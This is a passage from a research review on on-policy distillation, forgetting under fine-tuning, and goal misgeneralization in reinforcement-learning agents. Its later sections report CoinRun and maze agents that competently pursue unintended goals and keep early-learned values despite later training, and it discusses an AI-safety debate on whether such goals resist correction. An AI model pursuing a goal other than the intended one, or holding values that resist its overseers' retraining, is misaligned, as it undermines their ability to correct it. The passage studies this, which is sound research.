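The basic framework also has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first, so the problem resembles a single choice with an immediate result more than a sequence of states. Past recommendations do affect real audiences, so a recommender trained for long-term reward could accept fewer clicks today to make its audience more predictable next month.

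In the cooperation game, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it increases the discounted total whenever the discount factor is above 1/2. The same cooperative behavior is therefore correct when the discount factor is 0.9 and a failure when it is 0. Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing the learning algorithm, like choosing the score, is part of specifying what a system should do. A company that tries several recommenders on separate groups of users for some weeks and keeps the one with the best results is running an outer loop by hand, though Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

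## Language models trained on their own outputs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. It therefore changes its own input at every step, whereas a recommender changes its audience over months. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

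In most training, a language model receives the start of a text that a person or another model wrote and predicts the next token. It then receives the text's actual next token, whatever it predicted. In use there is no reference text, so the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. ALVINN had the same problem when it had to steer back from positions its driver never reached. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects remedies for exposure bias to DAgger, scheduled sampling (2015) and sequence-level training (2016), which also let a model learn from its own outputs.

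### Answers that end in loops

They measured the effect in compressed models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, in this case an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits instead of 16. Compression alone left three Qwen3 models unable to solve any problem on five tests that require a generated answer. The researchers then trained each compressed model to match the original's predictions on a fixed collection of text. This restored short answers much better than long ones:

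| Test | Tokens the original model generates | Share of the original's score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nine question-answering tests | None, it only rates given options | 86% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | About 130 | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | About 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | About 410 | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition maths) | About 3,200 | 16% |

The tests with longer answers are also harder, so the table can't show that length is the cause. The outputs are better evidence. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the smallest model at 2.79 bits ended 70% of its answers in a repeated phrase, compared with 12% for the original, and used up its token budget on 95% of the problems, compared with 27%. The two versions finished answers at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens and diverged only after that, as expected if each small deviation changes the input for the next prediction.

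### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student also generates the training text:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the answer and, at every position, supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
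4. The updated student answers new prompts.

According to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), off-policy distillation differs from on-policy distillation only in which model generates the text. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as a form of off-policy distillation that requires less information from the teacher, because each position supplies one sampled token instead of the teacher's full list of probabilities.

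The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives each 0.5, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.37 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.51. On-policy distillation usually puts the student first. The divergence is then an average weighted by the student's probabilities, so one can estimate it from the student's own text. If the student picks a token that it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.06, the log ratio is 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version, which scores only the sampled token, as the most common. Other versions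 compare the k most likely tokens or the whole vocabulary, which takes more memory.

The student's early tokens also determine which text it has to continue later, but not all distillation methods account for this in training. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that distillation over whole sequences is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so an early token gets credit for everything that follows it. Token-level distillation treats each prefix (the text up to a given position) as given and reduces the divergence there. Like a recommender trained on one click at a time, it does not account for how the current choice affects later inputs. Whole-sequence training could therefore reward the student for steering towards text on which it and the teacher easily agree, which token-level training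 does not do.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, list Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma among the models whose developers used on-policy distillation. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reported matching Qwen3's result, which equaled reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that distillation reached 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 GPU hours instead of reinforcement learning's 17,920, which is a tenfold saving rather than the thirtyfold one in the headline.

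Two research groups have published scores before and after on-policy distillation:

| Student | Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 21.4% | 48.0% | 62.8% (teacher) |
| Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 27.2% (uncompressed) |
| Qwen3-4B at 1.88 bits | HumanEval (programming) | 11.0% | 60.4% | 82.3% (uncompressed) |
| Falcon3-1B at 1.88 bits | MATH-500 | 12.4% | 16.2% | 23.0% (uncompressed) |

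The first row comes from *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the others from Chen, Liu and colleagues. Across their eight compressed models, the recovered share of the original score rose from 35% to 70% on MATH-500 and from 66% to 91% on HumanEval. In one model, the share of MATH-500 problems on which it looped fell from 70% to 17%.

Continuing the old training on fixed text for the same number of steps helped much less, so extra training can't explain the gain. But the new training also rewarded correct final answers and working programs, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the teacher's scores. The 0.6B model's teacher was a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, which may be why the 0.6B model scored slightly higher than its uncompressed original on GSM8K (43.1% against 41.6%).

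In *SWE-OPD* (2026), the student is a coding agent that fixes software bugs, and its history contains both its own messages and the output of the tools it runs. The teacher receives the same history but scores only the tokens the student generated. Because a history can exceed 128,000 tokens, the method stores the teacher's scores for only the student's most likely candidate tokens at each position.

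### A teacher faced with text it would not write

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher gives good guidance on whatever text the student produces. But during training, a weak student's half-finished, partly wrong answer may be unlike anything in the teacher's own output. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this reversed exposure bias. In ordinary exposure bias, a student distilled on the teacher's text encounters unfamiliar text when it is in use.

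One study used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a student with four billion parameters. The teachers consistently gave the tokens in the student's text lower probabilities than the student did, so their feedback mostly discouraged what the student had generated without pointing to anything better. This is weak evidence of a flaw in the teachers' feedback, because it would also be true of a perfect teacher. KL divergence is never negative, so on text sampled from the student, the student's average log-probability is always at least as high as the teacher's. A more informative result is that the teachers' predictions on the student's text moved further from their predictions on their own text as the text got longer.

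*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* directly tests how a student's partial answer affects a teacher that continues it. The researchers cut off the student's answers at different points and had the teacher finish each partial answer 32 times. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until it did little better than the student. In another experiment, scoring only the first 30% of each answer's tokens trained a 0.6B student about as well as scoring all of them, while scoring only the last 30% taught it almost nothing.

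This doesn't settle whether the teacher's later scores are wrong or just come too late to correct the answer. In DAgger's terms, recoverability would be poor either way, because even the expert can't repair an early mistake.

Three remedies limit how far the student can wander before the teacher's help arrives, or how much the late scores count.

- *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gives each token a weight that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as disagreement with the teacher accumulates along the answer. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, this raised the score after ten training steps from 42.4% to 49.3%, but the final score only from 48.0% to 49.7%.
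- Wang and colleagues let the student continue until its latest reasoning step becomes too unlikely under the teacher, with more tolerance where the teacher itself is uncertain. The program then goes back to the step where the teacher's rating fell most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training text keeps the student's wrong turn and adds the correction after it. The average improvement was about 3%.
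- Yan and colleagues cut the student's answers at random points, let the teacher complete them and train on the completions that pass a quality check. A small amount of such data gave further gains. Their method also works when the two models split text into different tokens, which makes scoring token by token difficult.

The second remedy is close to human-gated DAgger, with the teacher as the safety driver.

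### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

On-policy training also seems to cause less catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases a model's older skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on recorded answers, and under reinforcement learning, where it generates answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one and 0 otherwise. The reinforcement-learning algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the others.

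The starting model was Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters, trained in separate runs on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only answers that reached the right result. They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. In a fourth task, a robot model, OpenVLA, learned to pick up a can, and the researchers then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

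Since more training on the new task usually means more forgetting, the study trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. Scores on old tasks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell as supervised fine-tuning improved it, most sharply in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters produced the same trade-off on the chemistry questions.

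### Distance from the starting model

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a problem small enough to train on hundreds of times. They trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct, so "0" was a correct answer to a picture of an 8.

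The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), computed on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one. A single curve based on this quantity fit forgetting across training methods with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.58 for the best measure of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

They then chose the labels so that a supervised learner would end up as close as possible to the starting network while still getting every digit right. This learner forgot less than the network trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So forgetting seems to depend on the distribution a model ends up with, and the algorithm matters because it influences that distribution.

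Their explanation is that on-policy training is biased toward solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers preserves their 3:1 ratio, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Of all distributions over correct answers, this one is closest to the starting distribution in KL divergence, at −log 0.4, or 0.92. If a teacher's labels always contain the second answer, a model that fits them perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

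Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient methods such as GRPO converge to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof covers only a single choice with a reward of 0 or 1, and a class of models that generally excludes neural networks. It also uses the divergence with the fine-tuned model as the first argument. The best predictor of forgetting had the starting model first, but the other order did almost as well in the digit task (0.93).

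### On-policy data or a better algorithm

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than the source of their data. For example, GRPO also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely, and some researchers had attributed its resistance to forgetting to details like this. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues ran two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources and behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

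Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more models and tasks in *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The answers for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

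| Model and trained task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

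REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little in most cases. Learning less can reduce forgetting, but it can't fully explain these results, because on Countdown GRPO learned far more than supervised training and forgot nothing on average. Removing GRPO's usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

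The experiments also varied how fresh the data were. With supervised training on correct answers that the model itself had generated before training, the model still forgot severely. A supervised method that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting.

The KL explanation does not easily account for the failure of the first method. Keeping a model's own correct answers should lead to the closest solution, but the resulting models did not stay close. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 39.3 with this method and 4.1 with GRPO. The training set held at most five answers per prompt, and the model may have fitted those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them, a problem that fresh samples would prevent.

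Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. On MMLU, training the smallest Llama on the 70B model's answers led to a higher divergence than training it on its own old answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). They conclude that nobody yet fully understands the relationship. In their simulations with bell-shaped distributions, the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared if the starting policy had a single peak, and shrank when the new task lay far from anything the policy already did.

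### The size of one update

A policy with two options shows why the source of the data matters. Let option A earn a reward of 1 and option B a reward of 0. The policy is a softmax, which turns scores called logits into probabilities. If A has the logit z and B has the logit 0, the probability of A is

p = e^z / (e^z + 1)

Supervised training on an example labelled A raises log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to A. The derivative of log p with respect to A's logit is 1 − p, so the update to that logit is proportional to 1 − p.

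A policy gradient samples an option and multiplies the same kind of slope by the reward. With probability p, the policy picks A, and the update is 1 × (1 − p). With probability 1 − p, it picks B, which earns nothing and changes nothing. The average update is therefore

p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · 0 = p(1 − p)

Counting rewards relative to their average changes individual updates but leaves this expected value the same.

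| Probability of the rewarded option | Update from a label | Expected policy-gradient update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

When the rewarded option has probability p = 0.01, the gradient from a label is a hundred times as large as the expected policy gradient. The actual policy-gradient updates are also uneven, because the program often doesn't sample the rewarded option at all. If it samples five answers per prompt, as Chen, Razin and colleagues did, it misses that option 95% of the time. With 64 samples, the group size in *RL's Razor*, it still misses the option 53% of the time.

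A higher learning rate would not cancel the difference, because the ratio depends on p. Reinforcement learning changes the model most where it already gives the right answer some of the time, while training on labels changes it most where it would almost never have given that answer. This agrees with a test by Chen, Razin and colleagues, who lowered the learning rate of supervised training. The model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

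When a question has several correct answers, training on a label can also make another correct answer less likely. In the earlier example, a label containing the second answer raises that answer's logit by 0.9 and lowers the first answer's by 0.3, although both are correct. The policy gradient raises both logits, the first by 0.18 and the second by 0.06. Because the first rises more, the ratio between the answers drifts from 3:1 further towards the first. The convergence proof in *RL's Razor* avoids this drift by assuming that each update essentially reaches the reweighted distribution. But even a policy that ended up giving only the first answer would have a KL divergence of 1.20, about half that of the model trained on the second.

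### Correct labels that cause errors

Liang, Jin and colleagues, in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (1 October 2026), prove a version of this result for a larger model and show how correct labels can lead to wrong answers. In their model, the right answer to each prompt is one of two meanings, and each meaning has several wordings, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". All tasks share the same rule for which meaning is right, but they differ in their typical prompts and in the wording the teacher prefers. A linear softmax policy scores each wording and outputs the highest-scoring one.

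For a given policy and prompt, the policy-gradient update to the meaning points in the same direction as the supervised update, but it is multiplied by p, the probability the policy already gives to the right meaning.

If the policy starts with no preference among wordings, exact policy gradients never create one, because every correct wording earns the same reward. Supervised training on a teacher's outputs instead copies the teacher's preference and ties it to the features of the new task's prompts. Suppose the teacher always uses "Indeed" for yes and varies its wording for no. Training then raises the score of "Indeed" on prompts that resemble the new task's. On an old prompt with similar features, "Indeed" can outscore every way of saying no, even though the right answer is no.

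Liang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a policy that makes no errors on an old task starts to make them after a limited amount of supervised training on a new one, but not after reinforcement learning. The supervised errors shrink to zero if training continues long enough with small steps. In simulations of eight successive tasks with sampled prompts, reinforcement learning also caused errors, but fewer than supervised training at every learning rate. With exact average updates, the difference in errors disappeared when the teachers had no preferred wording.

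This gives one sufficient cause of forgetting in a model with single-token answers and fixed prompt features, but it doesn't show that the same cause is the main one in large networks that generate long answers.

### Retained skills and retained values

These studies measured test scores, output probabilities and, in one case, internal representations. A test score can fall because a model has learned the wrong answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs as in the starting model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56.

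Some of the largest losses may still come from models answering in the wrong format. After supervised training on Countdown, a number puzzle, the 8B Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while reinforcement learning left it at 42.0%. A model that treated every prompt as a number puzzle would lose every comparison, but it might still have its earlier knowledge. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored skills that had seemed lost.

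The researchers' tests of older skills included two sets of safety prompts, so there is some evidence that on-policy training preserves safe responses as well as knowledge. They suggest that an agent's own data are safer to learn from than internet content or the experience of other agents. But no experiment measured whether a model keeps its values, meaning what it tries to bring about in situations unlike the tests, so any claim that it does is an inference from these results. The KL divergence that predicted forgetting was measured only on prompts from the new task, and two models that give similar answers there may still act differently elsewhere.

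Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. If a harmful response has probability 0.01 and receives a penalty of 1, the expected update to its logit is −0.0099, the same size as the update for an equally rare good response with a reward of 1. Training corrects the harmful response only when the model samples it, on average once in every hundred samples, and makes no such correction on prompts that training never includes.

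## Maze agents whose early goals outlast later training

To find out which goal a trained system is pursuing, one needs a situation in which two possible goals call for different actions. Such situations are hard to build for a language model but easy in a video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built several for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and found agents that kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place. They call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

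### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and collects a coin. Collecting the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. In every level the coin lay at the far right, against a wall.

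They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the level competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The behaviour was the same across ten random seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it quite often, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The extra 3.63 points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, in which case the coin did not influence its behavior. A modified training method reached 65.42%.

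The agent's own choices did not cause this failure. In the earlier cases, a different policy would have collected different data. But a CoinRun agent that explored every corner of every training level would still have found the coin only at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and reaching the end therefore earned the same reward in every level the designers supplied.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and more such levels reduced it further. The incentive to seek the coin was small. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in about 55% of those levels, it misses the reward in the other 45%, which is about 0.9% of the total reward.

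Rohin Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and widened the region step by step. The agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

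### Colours, keys and a wall one can walk through

Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is the right one. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding times when the red line blocked the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Both colour and shape had identified the reward in training, and the agent had followed colour.

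An agent can learn a stand-in goal that doesn't perfectly match the real one. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn to value because they come up more often than rewards.

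A PPO agent also contains a critic, whose value estimates guide the agent's training. In CoinRun, the critic learned to give high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right on all 114 occasions, even though the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall.

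In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved performance every time, but requests based on the agent's internal state came only after the agent had made a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not use it to detect that a coin was out of place.

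Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed table of responses. In a small grid, they estimated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

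### Two stages of training

Developers train language models in several stages with different objectives, so it matters whether a later stage replaces the goals learned in an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents small enough to train in the hundreds.

The agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, where each cell was a wall with probability 0.2. The agent saw the maze as an image and moved one cell at a time. It earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it, with a limit of 200 steps per episode. Each episode used a new maze, but the goal object, for example a red cross, kept the same colour and shape throughout a stage.

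Each stage lasted 3 million steps of PPO. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents for one stage, one on each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for a second stage, which gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results would mirror each other.

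For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which, if either, the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

Nothing in training says what an agent should do with two objects, one or both of them unfamiliar, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

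P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A scores 100 points higher than object B, the agent chooses A 64% of the time, and if A scores 400 points higher, the agent chooses it 91% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This is possible only if an agent's choices are mostly consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also tends to prefer A to C.

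### Old values stay and new ones struggle

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. The usual preference for shape is the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither holds in general.

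The agents kept values from the first training stage after the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, valued crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents by comparing those whose first goal had a given feature with otherwise similar agents whose first goal had a different one. The feature scored much higher in the first group, even though the second stage had never rewarded it.

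Old values also inhibited new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The order of the training stages matters when the two goals share a feature. Agents often valued the cross much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. When the goals shared no features, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

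### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The agent reaches the object, as opposed to nothing, with probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v). Training increases p plus τ times the entropy of the choice, a term that favours some remaining uncertainty. Each step then changes w in proportion to

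(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) also governed rare answers in language models. The factor 1 − τv shrinks as the object gains value and reaches zero at v = 1/τ, where learning stops.

A simplified example shows how early goals persist and inhibit the learning of later ones. Suppose all features start at 0 and learn equally fast without affecting each other, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and learning stops when the goal object's value reaches 1. Training first on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. In the second stage, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each.

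| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value in the second row because the second stage contains no diamonds, so nothing lowers that value. The cross ends at half its usual value because red already accounts for much of the reward. Psychologists call the same pattern in animals blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young point out that their equations closely resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

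To fit the model, they added 190 agents that had trained with a distractor in the maze, an object that gave no reward. The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared across all 298 agents. The table gives the average KL divergence between the agents' actual and predicted choices.

| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the first stage | 0.204 |
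| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Best possible if values add up over features | 0.125 |

Ignoring the first stage raises the loss by 0.053, while ignoring the order of the stages raises it by only 0.002. The agents' history clearly matters, but the order effects, though real, account for little of the variation. Brown and Young suspect that their model does not fully capture them. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than equal odds did (a loss of 0.185 against 0.378).

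### What the mazes cannot settle

Each agent was trained with a single random seed, although the many similar combinations partly make up for that. All the agents used PPO and the same kind of convolutional network, which other researchers have found to favour shape over colour in ordinary image classification too. No agent was trained in more than two stages. Brown and Young mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of early values, but they did not test this.

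The main limitation for studying self-induced shift is that the experimenters changed the task between stages. The agents gathered their own data throughout, and no comparison shows whether that mattered. One could train a passive copy on another agent's recorded steps, as Ostrovski and colleagues did with Atari games, and see whether its early values last as long. Networks that learn from fixed datasets also show related effects. Easily learned features can suppress the learning of others, which is called gradient starvation, and networks can lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on. Brown and Young consider their findings consistent with both.

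### Two arguments about agents that act

AI-safety researchers disagree about whether an agent's early goals become more or less stable when it chooses its own data. They have debated this using a hypothetical boat race in which the only reward is for winning.

Suppose that, early in training, the network learns to steer left whenever the boat is in a certain lagoon. Steering left takes the boat in a circle back into the lagoon, where the same view triggers the habit again. The agent now spends much of its time there, so most of its training data come from there. Later updates may leave the habit unchanged or even strengthen it, because the agent seldom has the experience that would replace it. On this view, a goal learnt early determines much of the later training data.

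The opposing argument is that the boat's circles vary in size, and it wins sooner after a small circle than after a large one, so training favours smaller circles until they disappear. On this view, training gives corrective feedback on goals, because a habit that lowers reward is repeatedly compared with better alternatives. Defenders of the first view accept that this would happen if training continued forever, but reply that real training stops long before then.

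Much therefore depends on how often the agent does something other than follow its old goal. The model from the mazes can give a rough idea. Suppose that the old goal object is still in the maze but earns nothing, and the agent goes to it with probability q and to the new goal otherwise. In Brown and Young's equations, leaving out the entropy term, each step lowers the old object's value in proportion to q(1 − q):

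| How often the agent goes to the old goal | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |

At 99%, correction is slow because the agent hardly ever gets the reward that would show the new goal to be better, as the first argument predicts. Around 50%, correction is fast, as the second predicts. At 1% it is slow again because following the old goal now loses the agent almost no reward, and some of the old goal's value can survive and influence behaviour elsewhere. The entropy term, which rewards varied behaviour, raises the correction at 99% to about 0.042 with the fitted value τ = 0.698. These numbers come from a model and have not been measured in a network.

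### How the arguments fare against the evidence

The original CoinRun result supports neither argument. Its training levels contained no experience that would have corrected the agent, so the agent could not have been avoiding it.

The persistence in the mazes gives little support to the first argument, because the goal was the only object in the maze during the 108 agents' second stage. Unless the two goals were the same, an agent could not pursue its old goal object or find out that it had become worthless. The old goals also did not keep agents from finding new ones. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but it recovered quickly. In a maze of 64 cells, a wandering agent will soon bump into the new object. A larger world, where an agent could pursue its old goal for whole episodes, would be a harder test.

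Inhibition is closer to what the first argument predicts, though the mechanism is different. The red-diamond agent learned little about crosses because its preference for red already took it to the red cross and earned the reward, which left nothing to correct. For some goals with a shared feature, the reward didn't drop at the switch. An early goal can thus limit later learning by earning enough reward, even if the agent doesn't avoid anything. A supervised learner that already predicts the right label from one feature likewise learns little about the others.

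The best evidence for the second argument is the CoinRun agent trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels. Running to the end sometimes lost it reward, and it mostly learned to go for the coin. But this correction fails when levels that separate the two goals are too rare, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured the threshold.

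### Choosing the levels where the agent does badly

A level is called distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the stand-in goal can do badly on the real one. If the stand-in goal is reaching the corner and the real goal is reaching the cheese, a maze with the cheese away from the corner is distinguishing. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the stand-in goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. With α at 1%, an agent could lose all the reward in every distinguishing level and still be within 1% of a perfect average.

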